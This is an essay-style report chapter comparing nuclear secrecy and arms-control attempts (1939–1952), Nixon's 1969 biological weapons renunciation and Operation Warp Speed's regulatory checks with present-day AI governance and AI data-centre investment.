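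In May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Turner delayed publication at Szilard's request. In June, two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection with bombs published the first step of the same process, drawing protests from as far away as Britain.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used the protests to set up a working system. As chair of a National Research Council subcommittee, he wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group passed the harmless ones and held back the rest, promising their authors eventual credit. Within a few weeks the censorship was complete, without any government order. Ernest Lawrence wrote to Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier,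 but that American physicists were now "essentially on a war basis".

The withheld carbon measurement is the best evidence that secrecy mattered. Publishing it might have saved the Germans from Bothe's mistake about graphite, and Weart thinks it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Secrecy also misled Soviet and British scientists, who neglected carbon too.

Katja Grace examined the whole campaign in a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), gives her conclusion that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events could have gone. But they may not have made much difference, since Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Grace also found that the Einstein letter Szilard helped to arrange led to a government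 uranium committee, but the committee doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American project.

Her caution about Germany seems right, although a working graphite reactor might have persuaded the German Army not to cut its uranium funding in December 1941. Even then, Germany would have needed plants on the scale of Hanford, in the middle of a war it was beginning to lose, so the carbon figure alone would hardly have been enough for it to build a bomb.

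Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was collapsing and the danger was now undeniable. His task was also easier because he didn't have to persuade laboratories abroad, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through a few editors. But his system controlled only publication, so it slowed the spread of results without slowing the American research that produced them. The same physicists were soon helping to build the bomb.

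### Bohr and the first plans for international control

Bohr wanted governments to work out how to control the bomb before it existed. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on control. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he warned of an arms race and called for a full exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security". He did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement or in what order states would make concessions, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) observe in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these years written partly for its lessons about AI.

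Roosevelt disliked contradicting people to their faces, so Bohr left believing that he had made an impression. Roosevelt had mainly begun to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. In September Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's proposal and agreed that officials should look into his activities. Soviet spies had already reported the project to Moscow, so the refusal kept little from Stalin. It did rule out approaching him before the bomb became a source of pressure, though there is no good evidence that he would have welcomed an approach.

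Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised Stimson that same month that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing scientific information, but not manufacturing or military details, and setting up international inspections. In November 1945 Bush worked out the stages. States would first exchange basic science, then gradually admit inspectors and share information about materials and plants. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, by then Secretary of State, had expected the bomb to strengthen his negotiating position with the Soviet Union. When he found that it did not, he adopted a version of Bush's plan, and in December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

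### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Byrnes asked Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to prepare an American proposal. A group of consultants led by Oppenheimer did most of the work and finished in March 1946.

The consultants believed that inspection alone would not be enough. A reactor built to produce electricity also makes plutonium, so inspectors in a national plant would have to judge what its operators intended. To avoid this problem, the consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. States could operate less dangerous reactors under its licence and inspection. A state that built a plant reserved for the Authority would break the agreement, whatever reason it gave.

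The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no single country would hold all of them. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its history of the plan that the consultants were counting more on cooperation and early warning than on punishment.

The report had technical and political gaps. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element to make it unsuitable for bombs. They admitted that a determined state could reverse this with a large effort, but they still relied on it too much. Groves and several scientists criticised the idea almost at once. The consultants also left open whether the United Nations would destroy the existing American bombs or keep them. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was probably deliberate, because supporters of international control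 disagreed about it.

### Why Moscow objected to the order of steps

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American case. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for someone else's report and changed it considerably. He opened on 14 June 1946 with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005, a retrospective for the Carnegie Endowment). Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded with his own plan.

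| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | UN authority owns and runs them | UN authority owns or manages them | States keep them but may not make weapons |
| Uranium mining | UN authority | Private firms, under licence or inspection | States |
| Violations | Early warning and cooperation | Swift punishment, with no veto | National courts, with the Security Council veto intact |
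| First step | Gradual exchange of information | Survey of Soviet resources | Ban on weapons |
| American bombs | Given up in the last stage | Given up in the last stage | Destroyed within three months |

Under Baruch's scheme, the Soviet Union would have had to disclose its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could go on making more. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, compared it to a card game. He said the Soviet Union's only two cards were what the United States did not know about its scientific progress and its uranium, and Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to play. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped after the first step and lost little.

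The survey would also have shown American bombers where to strike, and Soviet leaders had some reason to fear this. During the American monopoly, several generals and well-known journalists advocated preventive war, and even Bertrand Russell, who had been a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten it. But Gromyko's order of steps was no fairer, because the United States would have had to destroy its only atomic advantage within months and trust Soviet courts to punish Soviet violations.

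Baruch spent much of his effort trying to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to block punishment of treaty violators. The veto mattered less than he thought. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the real sanction would be war, which the others could choose with or without a vote. By then Baruch had told the public so often that restricting the veto was essential that he had little room to compromise.

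In December 1946 the commission approved his plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a rejection.

### Could different terms have worked?

Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to entrench American dominance. They infer that a rival will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

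Zaidi and Dafoe accept that the order of steps was a serious obstacle, but they think the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would probably have been enough. Stalin had committed to building a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up a Soviet bomb. Many American officials were also reluctant. They expected to keep their monopoly for years and wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army. Some had supported international control only on terms that required no sacrifice from the United States.

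They also describe a problem that would have remained even between more willing governments. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure the United States would have learned enough to endanger the Soviet Union, while a less intrusive scheme could have missed a secret programme. Verification was supposed to replace trust, but the two governments would have had to trust each other to accept either scheme.

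The dates support Zaidi and Dafoe. The RAND explanation accounts well for the rejection of this plan, but it doesn't show that Stalin would have accepted a better one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also complicates the lesson about fairness. It recognised five nuclear powers and barred other signatories from acquiring the bomb, yet most governments signed in return for help with civil nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. States will sometimes accept an unequal agreement if they get something for it and have no better option. In 1946 the Soviet Union thought it had a better option, building its own bomb.

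Both governments also knew too little about the advantage they were arguing over. In January 1946 American war planners assumed they could use 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Truman was shocked to learn in 1947 how small the stockpile was. The Americans knew just as little about Soviet progress. Houghton, in a University of Maryland dissertation, describes a consensus in Washington that the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

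### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

The Soviet test revived interest in the hydrogen bomb, which Edward Teller had promoted since the war. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make forms of hydrogen fuse, and designers can make it more powerful by adding fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash programme to build one.

The advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October 1949, and all eight present advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Nobody yet knew how to build it, but they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. They believed that its main use would be to destroy very large cities, and that fission bombs already gave the country enough power to retaliate. They recommended producing more fission weapons, so they were not asking for disarmament.

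Six of the eight wanted the United States to commit itself never to build a hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made their position depend more on other countries, suggesting that the United States invite all nations to pledge not to develop it. Instruments outside a country's borders would probably detect any test there, so the pledge would not need inspectors. This was a considerable advance on the 1946 proposals because it avoided the intrusion that Stalin had refused.

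The commission split three to two against a crash programme. Senator McMahon and the military chiefs wanted one. Truman referred the question to Acheson, now Secretary of State; Lilienthal, now chairman of the commission; and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense. They met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when they said yes, he decided to go ahead. Two days later the British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, who had done early work on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos. In March Truman made the programme a matter of the highest urgency.

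At no point in those months did the American government ask Moscow whether it would accept a mutual ban.

The scientific case for restraint then weakened. Calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's original design would not work, but in early 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that would, using radiation from a fission bomb to compress a separate container of fusion fuel. Oppenheimer later called the new programme "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue about it on technical grounds. In 1949 the advisers had relied partly on the difficulty of building the weapon, and the new design removed that argument.

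The last attempt came in 1952 from Acheson's advisory panel on disarmament, which Oppenheimer chaired and Bush sat on. The panel proposed that the United States postpone its first full test and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither would conduct one. Bush also thought a president about to leave office should not hold the test just before an election. Senior officials rejected the idea in October because they feared losing time while Soviet work continued. Truman preferred to test after the 4 November election but did not order a delay.

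The United States exploded the device on a Pacific atoll on 1 November 1952. The explosion was equivalent to 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 700 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a weapon that used some fusion, but its design could not produce an explosion that large. In November 1955 it tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb that worked on the same principle as the American one.

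### Whether restraint could have held

The strongest evidence against a bargain comes from Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who later became a dissident. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, would have seen any American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have continued work on the bomb in either case. Soviet theoretical work on it had begun by 1948. A ban on tests would also have let both sides design weapons and prepare to test them at short notice.

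But the United States could have held back without trusting Stalin. It had several hundred fission bombs by 1952 and a large lead over the Soviet Union. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the country could have waited for a Soviet test and caught up before the delay mattered much. He knew how the race had turned out, which Truman's advisers did not. They also remembered that experts had misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by almost four years. Still, waiting a few months in 1952 would have done little harm.

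Those months might have mattered, because Stalin died in March 1953. Nobody in Washington could have planned on that, and his successors might have refused too. But in 1963 the two governments agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and each relied on its own instruments to check that the other complied. Detection was less advanced in 1952, but a test equivalent to several million tons of TNT was about the easiest kind to detect. The main obstacle to the panel's proposal was therefore a lack of political will. There was also very little time to negotiate, because officials considered the idea only a few weeks before the test.

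### Brief political openings and their limits

Zaidi and Dafoe are more surprised that international control got so far than that it failed. In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, formally proposed handing its atomic plants to an international body, which would have seemed absurd two years earlier. They infer that a spectacular new technology and a sense of international crisis can briefly make radical proposals respectable. Hiroshima had shown the danger, the war had discredited ordinary diplomacy, and governments were already creating new institutions such as the United Nations. The atomic scientists also used their new fame to argue for control.

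This opening was very short. By the time Oppenheimer's group finished its report in March 1946, a Soviet spy scandal, a dispute over Soviet troops in Iran and Churchill's "Iron Curtain" speech had already damaged American support for a deal. Because wartime secrecy had kept nearly everyone from working on the problem before August 1945, the first detailed plan arrived as the opportunity was closing. The scientists also lost time to the fight over the domestic atomic energy law. People who want an international agreement on AI would have a better chance if, before any crisis, they had a workable draft that set out the order of steps and how to verify compliance.

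*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty language based partly on earlier arms control, but warns that precedent shows only that such mechanisms are feasible, not that they will work. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws the lesson that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more practical than one powerful monopoly. The history after 1946 gives that view some support. The United Nations dissolved its atomic commission in 1952, but the weaker IAEA, which began work in 1957, has lasted.

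The evidence for openings is thin because it comes mostly from one failed episode. A deeper objection for AI is that the nuclear proposals depended on boundaries that another government could recognise, such as a plant that only the international authority might run or an explosion that instruments could detect. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that nuclear-style governance may suit AI if it is very dangerous, takes substantial resources and depends on physical assets that outsiders can monitor. A large data centre might be such an asset, but outsiders cannot detect a model becoming dangerous as they could detect a hydrogen bomb test.

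Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that the value of AI rises gradually, which would make this harder because a government could always gain something by going slightly further. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons bring little further strategic advantage once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, and that AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. If they are right, the mutual vulnerability that Boudreaux and colleagues credit for the Non-Proliferation Treaty may never arise between AI powers. Negotiators would then have to choose a limit themselves and persuade each side that stopping there was safer than trying to get ahead.

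## Biological weapons in 1969 and Covid vaccines in 2020

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced all American biological weapons, without a treaty and without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Nobody had managed anything comparable with nuclear weapons between 1939 and 1952, so his decision is a good test of whether a government can stop a weapons programme that already works. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid vaccines in 2020, tests whether an urgent programme has to drop its checks to go fast.

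### The arsenal Nixon gave up

The US Army began work on germ weapons during the Second World War. By the late 1960s, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, it had stockpiled seven agents: two lethal bacteria (anthrax and tularemia), three microbes meant mainly to make people too ill to fight, and two toxins (poisons that living things produce). The Army had loaded them into bomblets and spray tanks stored in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff Arsenal.

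*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) gives some of the quantities, including more than 200 pounds of anthrax and 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. The Army had also blown clouds of Q fever, an incapacitating disease, over vaccinated volunteers in Utah. Testers had dropped light bulbs full of stand-in agents in the New York subway.

After 25 years, the programme had only just produced a usable arsenal. But closing the programme threatened few jobs and no investors, because it was far smaller than the Manhattan Project and had no private customers.

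Congress had again known little about weapons programmes. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, records that Richard McCarthy, a congressman from Buffalo, watched a television report on chemical weapons in February 1969 and later indicated that the broadcast showed how little Congress had known.

### Six months of review

The first request for a review came from inside the government. On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a study of chemical and biological weapons because he expected public criticism of them to grow. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, commissioned the study on 28 May.

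The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an index of the surviving documents, shows how the work progressed. The Defense Department was late with its contribution, and Kissinger extended the deadline to October. At the end of that month, officials from several agencies spent 90 minutes on a draft and asked for seven changes, including a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research. The National Security Council talked mostly about chemical weapons at its 18 November meeting, which suggests that the biological question was nearly settled by then.

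The military case for the weapons was weak. Germs take days to make people ill, the wind can blow them off course, and some can spread beyond the target. Nixon spoke of their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The biologist Matthew Meselson, who had been a colleague of Kissinger's at Harvard, had sent Kissinger studies arguing that the weapons were highly risky and of little use. The president's scientific advisers had recommended ending the offensive programme and destroying the stocks. Laird also wanted to keep only defensive research, and the State Department agreed.

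Nixon also had political reasons for the decision. The Vietnam War had made chemical and biological weapons a target for protest, and he wanted credit as a peacemaker. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved it.

Nixon's formal order, the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced biological weapons but let the United States keep chemical weapons for retaliation. It also allowed research into offensive biological techniques where defence required it. The order left the status of toxins unclear, because they are chemicals that organisms make, and Nixon had to renounce them separately in February 1970. The CIA ignored the ban on a small scale. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that it had kept 100 grams of anthrax, as well as smallpox and other agents.

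Even so, this was a real stop, and it was reached very differently from the decisions of 1944 and 1945. The Manhattan Project's leaders never held a formal review after the evidence from Strasbourg. In 1969 the president asked whether the country still needed the programme, and the people who answered included scientists and diplomats with no stake in it.

### A treaty without inspectors

The United States then supported a British draft treaty, which became the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention bans the development, production and possession of germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. More than a hundred countries eventually signed. The convention does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

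The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Defectors later described an enterprise with tens of thousands of employees. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992 that the programme had continued.

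Wampler suggests that the Soviet government suspected the Americans of cheating too. It had some grounds, since the defensive exception was wide, and in 1964 a retired American general had proposed spreading brucellosis over the Soviet Union to halt an invasion of Western Europe. News of the CIA's hidden stock would have confirmed the suspicion, but it came out in 1975, after the Soviet expansion had begun, so it may have helped to keep the programme going but cannot have started it.

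Inspection would have been difficult in any case, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring to the convention. The administration doubted that inspectors could verify compliance, and it wanted to protect defensive research and commercial secrets.

The Soviet violation damaged the convention much more than it damaged Nixon's decision. American officials had concluded that they did not need biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so secret Soviet stocks gave them no strong reason to start again. By contrast, a country that gives something up only because its rival promises to do the same has to know whether the rival is keeping that promise.

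### Did nuclear weapons make the decision easy?

A sceptic can reply, with good reason, that the United States gave up biological weapons only because it had something better. William Safire, a Nixon speechwriter, recalled the president saying he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The United States also had an interest in discouraging a cheap weapon that might let poorer countries threaten it. If so, Nixon made a sensible trade, and his decision is weak evidence of whether a government would give up a weapon it thought essential.

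But the nuclear arsenal alone cannot explain the decision. The United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 and went on developing biological ones for another 24 years. Nixon kept the chemical weapons, although nuclear weapons could have replaced them as a deterrent just as well. The Soviet Union also had a huge nuclear arsenal, yet it expanded its biological weapons programme. Nuclear weapons made it safe for the United States to give up biological ones, but officials still had to recognise this, and in 1969 protest and a formal review made them examine the question.

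The objection limits the lesson for AI more than it refutes it. A government might give up a particular use of AI that is dangerous and adds little to what it can already do. Nixon's example helps much less with superintelligence, which some officials expect to bring a decisive advantage that nothing else could match.

### Operation Warp Speed

The United States announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between the health and defence departments. Its goal was 300 million doses of Covid vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. According to BioCentury, critics dismissed the timetable because nobody had ever developed and won approval for a vaccine against a new pathogen in under four years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, just under seven months after the launch.

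GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the government's commitments by the end of 2020 at about $13 billion. A scientific review, *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, gives more than $18 billion for development and advance purchases. The lower figure is about 0.06% of American output in 2020, roughly a seventh of the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year.

The programme backed six vaccines of three types. All of them train the immune system to recognise the spike protein on the surface of the virus, but they deliver it in different ways:

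- Pfizer and its partner BioNTech, and separately Moderna, used messenger RNA, a molecule carrying the instructions from which the body's own cells make the protein.
- Janssen and AstraZeneca put the instructions inside a harmless virus.
- Novavax, and Sanofi with GSK, made the protein in a factory and injected it.

No regulator had licensed a messenger RNA vaccine before, whereas vaccines using factory-made protein were a proven method. Officials backed more than one type because they could not tell which would fail, much as the uranium committee had in 1942.

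Vaccine companies normally test a product in a few dozen people, then in hundreds, then in thousands, and build up large-scale production late. Companies told GAO that they do this partly to limit their financial risk, since each stage is expensive and shows whether the next is worth paying for. Warp Speed took over much of that risk. Simunaci's *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe* reports that the program paid for the production of five of the six vaccines during trials. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have thrown the doses away.

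Companies also overlapped the stages of testing and ran some animal studies alongside the human trials. Like Groves, officials put their suppliers first in line, by placing priority ratings on 18 supply contracts. They also arranged visas for foreign technicians.

Warp Speed was only partly responsible for how quickly the vaccines arrived. Years of research on related coronaviruses had already shown how to hold the spike protein in the right shape, and Pfizer ran its main trial without the programme's support. Officials were also much less successful at manufacturing than at development. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the target. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief scientist, had promised a few hundred million by the end of 2020, a figure BioCentury says was wrong by a factor of ten. More money could not immediately fix the shortage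 of trained staff or the delays in chemical deliveries, which now took four to twelve weeks instead of one.

### The checks that stayed

Slaoui said his team had worked out "the parts we can accelerate and those we shouldn't". They mainly kept the large trials. Pfizer's had about 43,500 volunteers and Moderna's about 30,400. In each, half received the vaccine and half a placebo.

The FDA had said in June that it expected a vaccine to be at least 50% effective, with the lower end of the statistical margin above 30% (Mezher, 2020, *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials*). The second condition kept a weak vaccine from passing by luck. Efficacy is the share of illness that a vaccine prevents. When the groups are the same size, it is one minus the ratio of cases among the vaccinated to cases in the placebo group. Pfizer's trial had 8 cases among the vaccinated and 162 in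 the placebo group, so its efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. The lower end of the margin was 90%, far above the FDA's 30% minimum.

Independent boards of doctors and statisticians monitored the trials. When a volunteer in Janssen's trial fell seriously ill, the company stopped giving doses until the board and the FDA had reviewed the case. The FDA also wanted at least half the volunteers followed for two months after their last dose, because its scientists judged that most harmful effects would appear by then.

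By law, the FDA may authorise a product in an emergency if the evidence suggests that it may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. At the end of March 2020 the agency used this power, on very little evidence, to authorise hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Donald Trump was promoting. It revoked the authorisation in June after concluding, PBS reported, that the drug probably did not work and could harm the heart. The FDA chose to set a much higher standard for Covid vaccines than the law required, and it announced the main threshold before any results came in.

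### The pressure of autumn 2020

Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November. On 22 August he wrote on Twitter that the "deep state" at the FDA was delaying the trials. In September the agency sent the White House its formal guidance for vaccine makers, including the two months of follow-up, which made authorisation before the election practically impossible.

The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis gives the fullest account of what followed. White House officials objected to the two-month follow-up period and held the guidance back. Trump called the guidance a political move and said the White House might not approve it. Stephen Hahn, whom Trump had appointed to run the FDA, refused to change it, arguing that any change would leak to the press and further reduce public confidence in vaccines.

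On 6 October the FDA got round the obstacle by putting the two-month requirement into an appendix to the briefing papers for its outside advisers and publishing the papers without asking permission. Later that day Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, told Hahn that the formal guidance was approved. Trump called the guidance "another political hit job".

The panel had a Democratic majority, and Republicans called its work politically motivated (Stars and Stripes, 2022). But the account of the main events rests on Hahn's testimony, emails from the time and Trump's public statements, not on the panel's judgement.

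A rushed vaccine faced other obstacles besides Hahn. The FDA had told companies about the follow-up period in the summer, while they were designing their trials. In September nine of them publicly promised to apply only after large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. They also had a commercial reason to keep that promise, since healthy people will not take a vaccine they distrust.

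The pressure continued until the FDA authorised the first vaccine. On 11 December, when the agency had almost decided on Pfizer's application, Trump told Hahn on Twitter to get the vaccines out "NOW". Press reports said Meadows had demanded Hahn's resignation if the FDA did not authorise the vaccine that day. The FDA did so, but Hahn had told Meadows the evening before that it would go ahead. The threat may have sped up the authorisation by a few hours, but there is no sign that it changed the decision.

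Caution did some harm, because thousands of people were dying every day. Pfizer announced its first efficacy results on 9 November and applied on 20 November, so the two-month rule seems to have delayed the vaccine by a week or two at most. The FDA then took three weeks to decide, while Britain authorised the same vaccine on 2 December. The FDA could probably have saved some lives by deciding faster, without lowering its standard.

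The same agency had been much weaker in August. The day before the Republican convention opened, it authorised blood plasma from recovered patients as a treatment, although government scientists doubted the evidence. Hahn badly overstated the benefit at a White House press conference and later apologised. The law, the president and the commissioner were the same in October, but for vaccines the agency had a published threshold, large controlled trials and companies unwilling to apply early, so giving way would have been much more visible.

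The FDA was not fully outside the programme either. It belonged to the health department, which helped to run Warp Speed, and the president could dismiss the FDA's head. Hahn later told the panel that the government should seriously consider making the agency independent of the department.

### Overlapping steps in 1943 and 2020

Warp Speed saved time much as Groves had, by paying for production before anyone knew whether the product would work. But the vaccine doses made in 2020 stayed in storage until the FDA had seen the trial results, whereas no American body outside the chain of command could refuse the use of the bomb in 1945. Britain had a veto, but it was a partner in the project and hardly an outside judge.

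Warp Speed gave up much of the financial protection of testing in sequence, but kept nearly all the protection for the people who would take the vaccine. This is good evidence that an urgent programme can move fast and still require outside approval, at least where waiting for money and factories causes much of the delay. It does not show that checks have no drawbacks, or that a programme with a shorter deadline could keep all of them.

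Foreign competition did not lead the FDA to lower its standard either, even when Russia approved its own vaccine before the large trials, in August 2020. Keeping the standard was easier than it would be with a weapon, because Americans lost nothing when Russians had a vaccine first.

### What an approval gate for AI would need

An approval gate is a point that a product cannot pass until an outside body approves it. For AI, that body would need agreed tests. The FDA could compare Covid cases in two groups, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its most dangerous behaviour may be rare. Testers would probably have to measure particular dangers separately, such as whether a model can get round its operators' controls or help someone make a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that no level of AI capability has special significance is less of an obstacle than it seems, because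 the FDA's 50% efficacy threshold had no special significance either. It was useful because the FDA chose it before anyone knew which vaccines would pass.

Someone would also need the legal power to refuse approval. A company may not sell a new vaccine in the United States until the FDA agrees, so the company has to produce the evidence, and the product stays off the market if the regulator delays. Testing that a developer can ignore, or that only produces advice, doesn't give anyone this power. The events of 2020 also suggest that the regulator should have some protection from dismissal and the right to publish its criteria without permission. A government that had declared a race for AI would probably press its regulator at least as hard as Trump pressed Hahn.

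The hardest condition for AI to meet is that the product can be held back. A stored vaccine has no effect, and its maker gains little from it before approval. An AI company can use a finished model for its own research long before releasing it, and a thief can copy it. Models are also harder to recall. Some rare side effects of the Covid vaccines appeared only after millions of people had received them, and health officials could then restrict their use, but nobody can recall a model that users have already downloaded.

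A check at public release would therefore come too late for some of the dangers. Vaccine regulation offers a partial answer, because the FDA has to clear a trial before the first volunteer receives a dose, long before anyone applies to sell the vaccine. The equivalent for AI would be to require permission before a company trains a very large model or uses one internally. The regulator would need access to the company's computers and staff to know when the company was about to do either.

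## The commercial AI build-out measured against 1943

Operation Warp Speed could leave vaccine doses in storage until regulators made a decision, because the government had already paid for them. Companies building AI data centres are spending their own money and, increasingly, borrowed money, and they need revenue from customers to recover it. Their spending probably passed the Manhattan Project's peak share of the American economy in 2025, and it has roughly doubled in 2026.

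### What the builders spend

Five American companies do most of the building: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They use some of the computing power and rent out the rest, including to OpenAI and Anthropic. The five companies report capital expenditure in their accounts, which is money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and servers. Wachter and Wachter collected these figures in June for *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), which gives them in billions of dollars.

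| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The 2023 percentage assumes a GDP of about $27.7 trillion; the other percentages come from Wachter and Wachter. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their columns do not quite match calendar years.

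The companies have raised their spending plans since June. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that by the end of October the four largest expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, projects more than $800 billion for all five.

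The Manhattan Project grew faster at first. Its spending rose 21-fold between 1942 and 1943 and almost threefold the year after, then fell in 1945. The AI builders' combined spending has never grown much more than twofold in a year, but they started from large existing businesses, and their spending growth has accelerated for three years in a row. Higher prices account for some of the recent growth. The price of computer memory more than tripled in the year to early 2026, according to Apricitas (2026), an economics newsletter, which attributes the strain on manufacturers to the AI boom.

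### How Epoch AI separates AI from ordinary computing

The company totals are a poor measure of AI's share of the American economy because they include Amazon's warehouses and ordinary office equipment, and they cover spending worldwide. Understanding AI, an industry newsletter, estimates that only 70% to 75% of big technology companies' capital expenditure goes to the United States.

Epoch AI starts from national statistics instead, and adds three parts together.

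1. For computers and related equipment, it takes the trend in their share of GDP from 2015 to 2022 and extends it to the present. It attributes any spending above that line to AI.
2. For buildings, it uses the Census Bureau's figures for data centre construction.
3. For the equipment that connects the servers, official figures mix data centres with ordinary telecoms, so Epoch AI makes its own estimate. It takes the data centre sales of one supplier, Arista, and scales them up by Arista's share of the world market. It counts 70% of the result as American and adds an estimate for Nvidia's networking switches.

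*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), published by Epoch AI, reports that by this method AI accounted for about 0.8% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure accounted for about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% before the boom.

Most of the risk of error is in the first step. Epoch AI acknowledges that the growth above trend may include some spending on ordinary business computers. It may also miss some AI spending if companies have cut back on office machines to pay for servers. In the Federal Reserve note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) add that such estimates become less reliable over time because other changes also move spending away from the earlier trend.

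Company accounts provide a rough check. West (2026), in testimony to the Senate, put the four largest builders' spending at $130.65 billion in that same quarter, or about $523 billion at an annual rate. In 2022 those four spent $150 billion. If they would have kept spending that much without the boom, and if 70% to 75% of the increase went to the United States, AI's share was 0.8% to 0.9% of GDP. Two quite different methods therefore give similar answers, though the agreement is partly luck, since the calculation from company accounts leaves out Oracle and the smaller builders and assumes no ordinary growth after 2022.

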